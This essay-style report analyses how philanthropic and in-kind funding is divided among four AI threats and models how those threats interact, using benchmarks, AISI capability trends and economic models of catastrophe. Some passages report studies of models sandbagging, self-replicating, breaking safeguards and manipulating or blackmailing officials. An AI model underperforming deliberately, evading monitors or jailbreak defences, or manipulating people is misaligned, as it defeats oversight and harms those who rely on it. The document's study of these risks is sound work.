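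Secondary sources can also report pledges as payments. Zaremba wrote that the foundation was still finalizing its $130 million in resilience grants, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* recorded them as already made and used them to estimate that the foundation would give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. That estimate appears to include the money for biosecurity, cyber defense and young people.

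Even when a funder makes a firm commitment, the money may not be spent that year. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A planner estimating how much work will happen in 2027 should count part of each grant toward that year.

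Credits are also hard to count because their value to recipients may differ from their face value. At face value, OpenAI's $1 billion commitment is more than six times what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026. If recipients such as water utilities would pay only ten cents for a dollar's worth of access, the commitment is worth $100 million, which is less than the biosecurity figure. Nobody has published an estimate of what recipients would pay. The amount probably varies a good deal, because a model that finds weaknesses is of limited use to a utility with nobody to fix them. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that such organizations have long lacked staff and time as well as money. OpenAI does include training and technical help, but the application form for Daybreak access credits guarantees neither funding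 nor access.

OpenAI also gives this kind of help for biodefense. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes access to a biology model for vetted developers and US government partners. This access would not appear in a list of cash grants.

Counting broad budgets can overstate defense spending even when the money is real. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion includes disease research, and its early grants suggest that this part will be large. It announced $100 million for life sciences in April, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September. These total well over the $130 million for AI resilience. Some of the resilience money also falls outside the four threats because it funds research on young people.

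Finally, the same dollar can be counted twice. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so a list that included both Longview and its donors would count their gifts under two names. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* likewise reports directing over $200 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. Researchers also define AI safety differently. The *AI safety funder bulletin* credits Coefficient Giving with $400 million for 2025, but Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million. The $49 million difference is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave that year. Longview's $350 million for 2026 is an even rougher estimate, because the bulletin calculated it by doubling the increase shown on Longview's website over half a year.

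These problems prevent a precise total for each threat, but the broad pattern is fairly clear. Loss of control receives most of the philanthropic money, cyber defense has the largest single in-kind commitment, and biosecurity is growing from a smaller base. No program in the table is dedicated to mass manipulation of information.

### What the programs leave out

The OpenAI Foundation's closest funding to information defense is outside its resilience program. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits, with journalism and local media as one of three priorities. The grants are unrestricted and meant to help the groups explore how AI could strengthen their work. A well-funded local newspaper may make a town harder to deceive, though that isn't the grants' stated purpose. Macroscopic Ventures also gives to a cause it calls reason and democracy, which it keeps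 separate from AI safety.

Zaremba says the four areas were chosen because they combine large, near-term risks with the chance of immediate impact, but gives no specific reason for omitting manipulation. One reason could be that Bengio and colleagues found only weak evidence of real-world harm at the end of 2025. Funders may also assume that newspapers, social media companies and election officials already do this work under other names. The best split in the $600 million example gave nothing to information, so a funding gap is not necessarily a mistake. It would be one if the risk were larger than the other funders think, or unusually cheap to reduce.

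When funders explain their priorities, they often refer to what others spend. Zaremba notes that large companies can pay for their own cyber defense, so the foundation expects to concentrate on important organizations with fewer resources. Three months later, OpenAI's Daybreak program offered $1 billion in help to much the same organizations. The foundation's cyber grants could duplicate that help, as with the two newcomers who both chose cyber. They could also make it more useful, for example by paying for the staff a small utility needs to act on what the models find.

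For model safety, Zaremba acknowledges that AI companies already invest heavily, and argues for independent evaluators and public infrastructure to check their work. For biosecurity, a call for proposals from Coefficient Giving focuses on the danger itself, saying that AI could lower the barriers to developing novel biological weapons. Coefficient Giving also favors spending early because organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. It wants them to be ready for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, although it considers the amount and timing unclear. Its own main constraint is staff time, which suggests that a new funder with experienced grantmakers could add more than its budget alone would indicate.

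A threat with a large budget may still have gaps in what the money covers. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* argues that most money for AI risk goes to preventing the release of dangerous systems, and little to limiting the damage afterwards. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to advanced AI threats. It recommends, among other measures, training key officials to resist manipulation, bribery and blackmail by AI systems. A budget sorted by threat could list that training under loss of control even though it also protects against manipulation, so a funder looking for gaps has to read grant descriptions as well as program names.

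## Estimating how far AI progress raises all the threats together

The budget calculations so far have assumed that the four threats are independent, but they may not be. A model that reasons better, writes better code and works longer without help is more useful to a hacker, to someone planning a biological attack and to a propagandist, and it may also be harder to supervise. If general capability drives all four threats, they will tend to be severe in the same futures and mild in the others.

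The link between a model's abilities and the resulting damage can weaken at several points. Chin models each risk as a hazard that leads to an event and then a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Capabilities can therefore rise together without attacks rising together, and even if attacks do, they may not cause serious harm at the same time. There is good evidence that capabilities rise together, but much less that attacks or harms do.

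### One general factor in test scores

Most evidence on capability comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores on different tests are correlated. If the models that do well on one test do well on all of them, a single factor will explain most of the variation in scores.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Its twelve benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, instruction following and simulated paid work, and 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve. One component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance in those scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance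 across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

Other analyses give lower figures. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains about half the variance. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes one earlier study that found a general factor explaining 65.6 percent of the variance and another, of only 29 models, that found three factors. The result depends on the choice of models, tests and statistical rules, but most of this work finds a large general factor.

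The four threats require different kinds of skill, so it matters whether scores on different kinds of tests are also correlated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and an only slightly lower 0.68 between tests in different categories.

Some of this agreement reflects differences in release date. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a dataset that spans several years will show high correlations. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of that change is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

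A defender probably shouldn't remove the effect of release date, though a company choosing between two current models should. If next year's models are better than this year's at everything, the threats have a common cause, regardless of how two models released in the same month compare.

Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it helps on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them. The essay finds weak evidence for the contingent view in a second, smaller component, on which Anthropic's Claude models score high. These models were strong as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic chose to work on.

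Threats rise together in both worlds as long as developers invest in everything. The difference matters for defense because in a contingent world, a developer might be able to leave dangerous virology out of a model's training without making it worse at coding. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports early evidence that removing certain harmful data during training can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving benign ones, although it isn't clear how well this works in practice.

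### Trends in the dangerous skills

General benchmarks provide little information about persuasion or laboratory work. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced systems on skills closer to the threats, and it found steep gains over the same period for three of the four threats.

| Threat | What AISI measured | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success on tasks for people with one to three years' experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
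| Biological | Score on open-ended biology questions, relative to experts with PhDs | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
| Loss of control | Success on simplified steps toward self-replication | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |

These trends show that the average level of each skill has risen, but not that surprises in one area come with surprises in another, which is largely what dependence between threats means. Any two quantities that grow for three years will be correlated over those years. A planner can allow for a steady, well-understood trend by raising the estimate for each threat separately.

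Changes in the speed of AI progress are better evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did better than either trend predicted. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 if Mythos Preview is included.

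Progress in cyber and software skills therefore seems to have sped up at the same time. But these skills are closely related, and AISI has published no comparable series for biology or persuasion.

Progress has continued since then. Using METR's evaluations of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills used in AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

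AI progresses at different speeds in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine benchmarks and found that time horizons doubled every two to six months in software, mathematics and science questions. Horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, the only case that involved acting in the physical world, doubled about every 20 months. AI progress can therefore raise every threat but raise some much sooner than others.

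The doubling times hold up fairly well under reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons were less certain, because one plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon may also represent unequal gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

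It is less clear how far these gains extend to untidy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measurements with internal data from two AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's new tests include work that requires judgment, and that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A real attack is probably more like work that requires judgment than like a tidy test, since the attacker has to choose targets, cope with surprises and avoid detection.

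### Where the link weakens

Persuasion seems to depend less on general capability than the other skills do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in model size made models 1.59 percentage points more persuasive. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text, may produce larger gains. AISI found that small open-source models trained specifically for persuasion could rival much larger ones. A propagandist may therefore gain more from specialized training than from waiting for the next frontier model, in which case slower frontier progress would do less to limit this threat.

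In biology, knowledge has improved faster than practical results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which novices attempted cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production in a laboratory. Of the 77 participants with language models, 4 completed all three steps, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and models have improved since mid-2025.

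AISI's results are more worrying. Non-experts who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Taken together, the evidence suggests that AI removes the shortage of knowledge before the shortage of equipment and laboratory skill, so AI progress may raise the biological threat later and less than the cyber threat.

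A breakthrough in AI models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text could also raise the biological threat without changing the other three. Progress in specialized biology tools isn't fully separate from progress in general models, though, because general models can operate those tools. AISI credits part of the recent speedup in designing plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, to AI agents that use bioinformatics software.

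The danger of loss of control depends on whether a model acts against its operators, as well as on its ability. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for models reasoning about deliberately underperforming. It found no cases, but notes that its monitors could have missed some. General progress makes such behavior more dangerous if it occurs, but how often it occurs depends on how developers train their models.

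Safeguards further weaken the link between AI progress and a rise in all the threats together. Across the models in one public competition, AISI found almost no relationship between capability and resistance to attacks that try to extract harmful answers (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would mean that capability fully predicted resistance). Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into it. Companies have worked hardest on preventing biological misuse. Experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards in that area, but more than 7 hours to break those of a model released six months later. A new model may therefore help a hacker much more than it helps a would-be bioterrorist.

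Finally, people with access to a capable model may not attack, and an attack may not succeed. In AISI's latest tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenses, the model started with access to it, and AISI says such results do not show how these skills would work against defended systems.

Attacks in two areas can be much less correlated than the AI capabilities behind them. The benchmarks suggest a correlation of roughly 0.7 between capability in two areas. If the number of attacks in each area has a correlation of 0.5 with capability there, the relationships are linear, and the attacks have no other cause in common, the correlation between attacks is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.18. The correlation between the resulting harms would be lower still.

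Other shared causes could make the harms more correlated, however. A state at war might use several kinds of attack in the same month, and a cyberattack on hospitals would make an outbreak deadlier even if the two attackers were unconnected. So even when capabilities are strongly correlated, the harms may be only weakly correlated or strongly so, and nobody has measured the correlation in harm for AI threats.

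### A two-state model

An example with invented numbers shows how a common driver affects total risk. AI progress has a 25 percent chance of being fast, in which case each of two threats has a 34 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Otherwise progress is slow, and each threat has a 2 percent chance. At either pace of progress, the two threats are independent.

Each threat's average risk is 0.25 × 34 + 0.75 × 2, or 10 percent. The chance that both strike is 0.34² in the fast future and 0.02² in the slow one, so the overall chance is 0.25 × 0.34² + 0.75 × 0.02², or about 2.9 percent.

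| | Probability | Each threat strikes | Both strike | At least one strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 25% | 34% | 11.6% | 56.4% |
| Slow progress | 75% | 2% | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| Overall | | 10% | 2.9% | 17.1% |
| Two independent 10% threats | | 10% | 1% | 19% |

The common driver nearly triples the chance of a double catastrophe, from 1 to 2.9 percent, but lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 19 to 17.1 percent. The two risks add up to 20 percentage points with or without the driver, and that sum counts every double catastrophe twice. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 20 percent minus the chance of both. The driver concentrates the catastrophes in the fast future, which raises the chance of both by 1.9 points and lowers the chance of at least one by the same amount.

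The 1.9 points also equal the variance of the risk across the two futures: 0.25 × (0.34 − 0.10)² + 0.75 × (0.02 − 0.10)² = 0.0192. The threats are dependent only because the pace of progress is uncertain. If everyone knew that progress would be fast, both threats would be far more dangerous, but they would be independent.

The correlation between the two catastrophes is only 0.21, but if one happens, the chance of the other rises from 10 to 29 percent. This is because 85 percent of the cases in which a given threat strikes occur in the fast future. A modest correlation can therefore come with a large increase in the chance of both catastrophes. That chance matters most when a society can repair the damage, since two disasters at once may overwhelm hospitals and emergency services that could have handled either alone. If a single catastrophe would be irreversible, the chance of at least one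 matters more.

A common driver lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 19 to 17.1 percent only if each threat's average risk stays at 10 percent, so the drop is not a reason to want one. If the chance of fast progress rose from 25 to 50 percent, each threat's risk would rise to 18 percent and the chance of at least one catastrophe to 30 percent.

The model can also represent a threat that responds only weakly to general AI progress, which may be true of information manipulation. If one of the two threats had a 16 percent risk in the fast future and an 8 percent risk in the slow one, its average risk would still be 10 percent, but the chance of both threats occurring would be only about 1.5 percent. A threat with the same risk in both futures would be independent of the other. A planner should therefore estimate each threat's risk under fast and slow progress separately, instead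 of assuming one correlation for all pairs.

### Spending on the driver

Money can also go toward reducing the chance of fast AI progress, which raises all the threats together, instead of toward any one threat. In the two-state model, a catastrophe is 56 percent likely if progress is fast and 4 percent likely if it is slow, so each percentage point taken off the chance of fast progress lowers total risk by about 0.52 points. With four such threats instead of two, each point would lower total risk by about 0.73 points.

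Spending to make fast progress less likely reduces every threat, but it is not necessarily the best choice. Cutting the chance of fast progress from 25 to 20 percent would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe from 17.1 to 14.5 percent. A program that halved the chance of just one of the two threats, whether or not progress was fast, would lower it to 13.5 percent.

Pacing, which means slowing the development or release of the most capable models, is the only option that directly changes the chance of fast progress. It is also the hardest to buy, because a foundation can pay for research on how a slowdown might work but can't order companies to slow down. If only one company slows down, the others may take the lead. A slowdown would also delay the AI tools that defenders want.

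Evaluation, early warning and early access for defenders are meant to make fast progress less dangerous without slowing it. If they lowered each threat's risk in the fast future from 34 to 30 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall to 15.7 percent. The Federation of American Scientists recommends early-warning systems to detect dangerous capabilities and signs that AI is automating AI research. It also recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favor attackers and strengthening the use of AI in defense.

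The aim is an "adaptation buffer", AISI's term for the time between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it in practice. That time is short for cyber skills. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Safeguards on the closed models may not hold even that long, since AISI has found a way around them in every system it has tested.

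A head start of a few months gives defenders enough time to find and patch many software flaws, but not to build a vaccine factory or replace the control equipment in a country's water systems. It therefore helps more against cyberattack than against biological attack, and defenders can use it fully only if they have already paid for staff and plans.

Early warning also requires tests hard enough to show differences between models, and models are becoming too capable for the current ones. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons.

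Governments also have limited access to the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. AI probably drove much of that gain, but METR had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so a government acting on the warning would have to take much of it on trust.

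A warning also reduces risk only if someone responds to it. The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive early enough to change course. Time horizons are doubling roughly every four months, so if a ministry took a year to approve new spending, the newest models would by then have horizons about eight times as long as those of the models that prompted the warning. The ministry could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance which test results would release which funds.

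Relying on one evaluation program is also risky because a flaw in its tests could mislead defenders about every threat at once. Evaluation also does little about the parts of each threat that don't depend on general capability, such as access to laboratory materials or cheap persuasion training for small models. Spending on the driver is best treated as a fifth line in the budget. It should receive money only while the next dollar spent on it lowers total risk by more than a dollar spent on any single threat would.

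## Working out how reducing one risk changes the value of reducing the others

The benefit of removing one threat depends on whether the others would have caused a catastrophe anyway. Suppose two threats each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe so final that a second one would hardly matter. Removing one threat helps only when it alone would have caused a catastrophe, so total risk falls by 10 percentage points minus the probability that both would have caused one.

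| How the two threats are related | Total risk | Drop from removing one | Further drop from removing the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never strike together | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Independent | 19% | 9 points | 10 points |
| Two-state model of AI progress | 17.1% | 7.1 points | 10 points |
| They always strike together | 10% | 0 points | 10 points |

Once one threat is removed, removing the other is worth the full 10 points in every row, because it is the only one left. So unless the threats exclude each other, dealing with one makes it more valuable to deal with the other. Economists call such actions complements. The increase in value equals the chance that both threats would have struck, which is 1 point for independent threats and 2.9 points in the two-state model, where fast AI progress makes both threats worse.

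A committee that judges each program separately can miss this. In the two-state model, it would credit each program with 7.1 points, or 14.2 in total, although the two together remove 17.1. If the threats always struck together, it would reject both programs as worthless, leaving a 10 percent risk that the pair could have eliminated.

Baseline survival makes little difference when independent risks are small. Elga notes that Toby Ord also makes this point in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. In the $600 million example, eliminating the 1 percent information risk would lower total risk by 0.87 points before any other spending, and by 0.97 points once the best split has brought the other three risks down to 1 percent each, an increase of 12 percent. The reduction in total risk from each point taken off the loss-of-control risk increases by only 4 percent.

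Ord also proposes a rule that, when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, each should get funding in proportion to its contribution to total risk. *A critique of The Precipice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Ord's source states the rule only as a conjecture. It adds that some risks clearly are easier to reduce, since scientists understand biological threats much better than they understand misaligned AI. The rule also has a problem when threats depend on each other. If a threat's contribution is the amount by which total risk would fall without it, two threats that always strike together each contribute nothing, so neither gets any money.

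### High background risk

Background risk is the risk that a program leaves untouched. If the background risk is 10 percent and independent, removing a separate 10 percent risk lowers total risk by 9 percentage points. The reduction is 5 points if the background risk is 50 percent, and only 1 point if it is 90 percent.

The effect is much stronger over many centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reworked an influential estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of biosecurity. They assumed that spending $250 billion would cut the risk of human extinction from biological causes by 1 percent of its level, and that humanity would otherwise live on for a million years with a population of ten billion. Thorstad added the risk of extinction from other causes during that time. The following costs per year of life saved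 use one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of the biological risk.

| How long the reduction lasts | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| This century only | $1,800 to $5,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The original estimate, without background risk, was also $18 to $50. Thorstad estimates that the best global health programs cost about $100 per year of life. Many of the revised figures are higher than that, so on this reasoning the case for biosecurity is weaker for someone who thinks extinction is likely than for someone who thinks it unlikely.

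Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, explains why with a simple model. Every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Someone who survives this century's danger can then expect, counting this century, 1/r centuries of value. Taking f off this century's risk is therefore worth

f × v/r.

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 percent, and a whole century when it is 1 percent. If spending instead removes a given proportion of the risk, as in the $600 million example, halving a 20 percent risk has the same value as halving a 2 percent risk, because the larger cut exactly offsets the shorter future. A higher estimate of extinction risk then neither strengthens nor weakens the case for defense.

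The main exception is what Thorstad and others call the time of perils, in which risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in this century and the next, and 0.1 percent in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 percent, then adds about 16 centuries of expected survival, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20 percent forever. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the gain falls to about 0.4 centuries.

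Thorstad thinks the time of perils is probably not real, but even a small chance of it greatly raises the value of the cut. A planner who gives the two-century version a 10 percent probability, and otherwise expects a constant 20 percent risk, should value the cut at about 1.7 centuries, which is 17 times its value to someone who rules out the time of perils.

Most of this argument does not affect how to divide a budget already set aside for defense. A short future lowers the value of preventing a biological catastrophe and of preventing loss of control by the same factor, so it gives no reason to move money between them. It does affect whether to fund defense at all and whether to buy protection that lasts. In the table above, a permanent reduction is worth about 100 times as much as a temporary one when total risk is 1 percent per century, but only five times as much when it is 20 percent.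 A funder who expects a dangerous future should therefore pay a smaller premium for defenses that would still work in a hundred years.

### Catastrophes that a society can survive

The effects reverse if people survive the catastrophes but become poorer. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) study events such as pandemics and terrorist attacks, each of which permanently lowers consumption (what people have to live on). They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of current and future consumption that society would give up to avoid it.

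The simplest case has two periods. Consumption today is 1, and each of two catastrophes is certain to halve later consumption unless society averts it. Welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, so the first halving lowers it from −1 to −2 and the second from −2 to −4. The second drop is larger because losing the same proportion of consumption harms a poorer society more.

| | Later consumption | Total welfare at no cost | Willingness to pay | Total welfare if each costs 35% |
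|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 0.25 | −5 | | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.5 | −3 | 40% | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 1 | −2 | 60% | −4.73 |

Giving up a share w of consumption in both periods divides the welfare figure by 1 − w. Society would therefore give up at most 40 percent to avert one catastrophe, because −3/0.6 = −5, the same welfare as doing nothing. It would give up at most 60 percent to avert both, less than the 80 percent obtained by adding the separate values.

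If society faced only one catastrophe, averting it would raise welfare from −3 to −2, and society would pay 33 percent to do so. The threat of a second catastrophe raises that figure to 40 percent. Background risk therefore makes reducing another risk more valuable here, whereas it made doing so less valuable when catastrophes were final.

Now suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption. Averting either one alone is worthwhile, since the benefit is 40 percent. But after averting one, society would give up only 33 percent of what it has left to avert the other. That is less than the cost, so the best choice is to avert exactly one. It doesn't matter which, because the two are identical.

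### Choosing among several projects

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes arrive at random and can recur. Each kind has its own average frequency and its own range of damage, and the kinds are independent. Suppose averting catastrophe i costs a share τᵢ of consumption forever, and society would pay at most wᵢ to avert it while all the others still loom. The rule converts both shares into units of welfare:

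Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1.

The parameter η, called risk aversion, measures how sharply welfare falls as people become poorer. It was 2 in the two-period case, and economists often use values between 2 and 5. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that maximizes

(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the terms 1 + Kᵢ).

Benefits add while costs multiply, so each further project has to justify itself against a larger total. If society is going to avert catastrophe 1 in any case, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if

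B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁.

In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with η at 3, society would give up 60 percent of consumption to avert the first catastrophe and 20 percent to avert the second. Averting the second costs only 10 percent. Its ratio of about 2.4 would clear the hurdle of 1 used in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the hurdle here is 6.25. Society would give up 61.7 percent to avert both, so after giving up 60 percent to avert the first, it would give up only 4.3 percent of what remains to avert the second.

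A government also cannot simply pick the best project and then look for the next best. In another example, averting one large catastrophe costs a third of consumption (K = 0.5, B = 1), averting each of two smaller ones costs a fifth (K = 0.25, B = 0.6), and η is 2.

| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One small | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one small | 1.39 |
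| Both small ones | 1.41 |

Averting the large catastrophe is the best single project, but the best set of projects excludes it. Averting both small catastrophes costs 36 percent of consumption, only slightly more than averting the large one, and brings a fifth more benefit. Averting the large one as well would reduce remaining consumption from 64 to 43 percent, which is more than the added benefit is worth. A government that started with the large project would add one small one, find that adding the other made matters worse, and stop at 1.39.

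With η at 2, the score can be read as a multiple of consumption, so the mistake of choosing step by step leaves society only about 1.5 percent worse off in this example than the best choice would. The best set also depends on the size of the projects. Martin and Pindyck (2014) note in *Averting Catastrophes*, an earlier version of the study, that society should avert all three catastrophes if every cost and benefit were small enough. Dividing all the costs and benefits by ten is sufficient.

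Many small projects can still add up to a large one. If averting each catastrophe on a long list cost 1.5 percent of consumption and brought a benefit worth 2 percent, society should avert only 17 of them when η is 2 and six when η is 4. At very high values of η, it should avert only one. When η is 1, there is no such limit, and the ordinary rule of comparing each benefit with its cost is correct.

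### An application to seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven real dangers to show how it might work in practice. The losses below are their estimates of the average fall in consumption from one event, and the costs are the shares of consumption that society would have to give up permanently.

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Average loss | Cost to avert | Worth if η = 2 | Worth if η = 4 | Avert? |
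|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 2% | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | Only if η = 4 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Only if η = 2 |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Only if η = 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No |

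Each of the seven catastrophes is worth averting on its own, but the best set to avert contains five if η, the measure of risk aversion, is 2 and four if it is 4. Greater risk aversion strengthens the case for action on climate, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given year but would do great damage. It weakens the case for action on bioterrorism and storms, which are more frequent and milder. With η at 2, a planner who ignored the interaction and averted all seven would leave society less than 1 percent worse off than if they had averted only the best five.

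The inputs vary in quality. The frequencies of floods, storms and earthquakes come from records covering 196 countries. The figure for nuclear terrorism is roughly the average of two estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. For pandemics, Martin and Pindyck assumed that 3.5 percent of people would die and multiplied that figure by five, because people would pay far more to avoid a given chance of death than to avoid losing the same percentage of their income. The 2 percent cost of preventing a pandemic is a guess. Martin and Pindyck call the exercise rough and largely illustrative.

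The bioterrorism figures matter most for AI, and they now look optimistic. Martin and Pindyck thought an attack was unlikely to kill large numbers of people, so nearly all of the 3 percent loss comes from panic and disrupted trade. If an attack were as damaging as their pandemic and just as frequent as they assumed for bioterrorism, society would be willing to pay about 36 percent of consumption to prevent it when η is 2, rather than 4.7 percent. When η is 4, the formula gives no finite answer because severe losses grow faster than the model can discount them. For the same reason, the model can't represent extinction. As consumption approaches zero, its measure of welfare falls without limit, so society would pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction.

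### Which model fits which threat

The two approaches use more similar arithmetic than their conclusions suggest. Two catastrophes that each halve consumption leave a quarter of it, just as two independent 50 percent risks leave a 25 percent chance of survival. In both cases, averting one raises what is left from 25 to 50 percent, and then averting the other raises it from 50 to 100 percent. The second project therefore adds twice as many percentage points as the first.

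When losses are final, reducing one risk makes reducing the others more valuable. If what matters is whether humanity survives, raising the chance of survival from 50 to 100 percent is worth twice as much as raising it from 25 to 50. But when people live through the losses, reducing one risk can make reducing the others less valuable, because a richer society can bear losses more easily. For people living on a quarter of their former income, getting back to half is a greater relief than going from half to all of it.

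Loss of control best fits the model of final losses, while most cyberattacks and influence campaigns fit Martin and Pindyck's model. Biological attack fits both, because a local outbreak is survivable but a pathogen designed to spread worldwide might not be. Cyberattacks and influence campaigns also carry a small risk of final losses, for example if manipulation helped a group take power permanently.

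Martin and Pindyck split one type of catastrophe into subtypes, each with its own frequency, and treat the subtypes as separate. A planner could do the same with a threat of this mixed kind, dividing a 4 percent biological risk into, say, 3 percent for outbreaks that society would survive and 1 percent for those it would not. The planner could then ask how much each program reduces each part. Better hospital capacity might reduce the first part much more than the second.

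The size of the spending matters too. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so $600 million is less than a thousandth of 1 percent of it. A cheap program still raises the hurdle for the next one if it averts an enormous catastrophe. But the hurdle only excludes projects whose benefits are not far above their costs, so a program that costs this little and noticeably reduces the chance of a catastrophe should pass it easily.

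A small, fixed budget costs the same however the planner divides it, so the best split is the one with the largest total benefit. The planner should put the next dollar where it prevents the most expected harm. If the four threats in the $600 million example were survivable and equally harmful, the best split would be the same as when losses are final, even though the value of one program depends on another differently in the two models.

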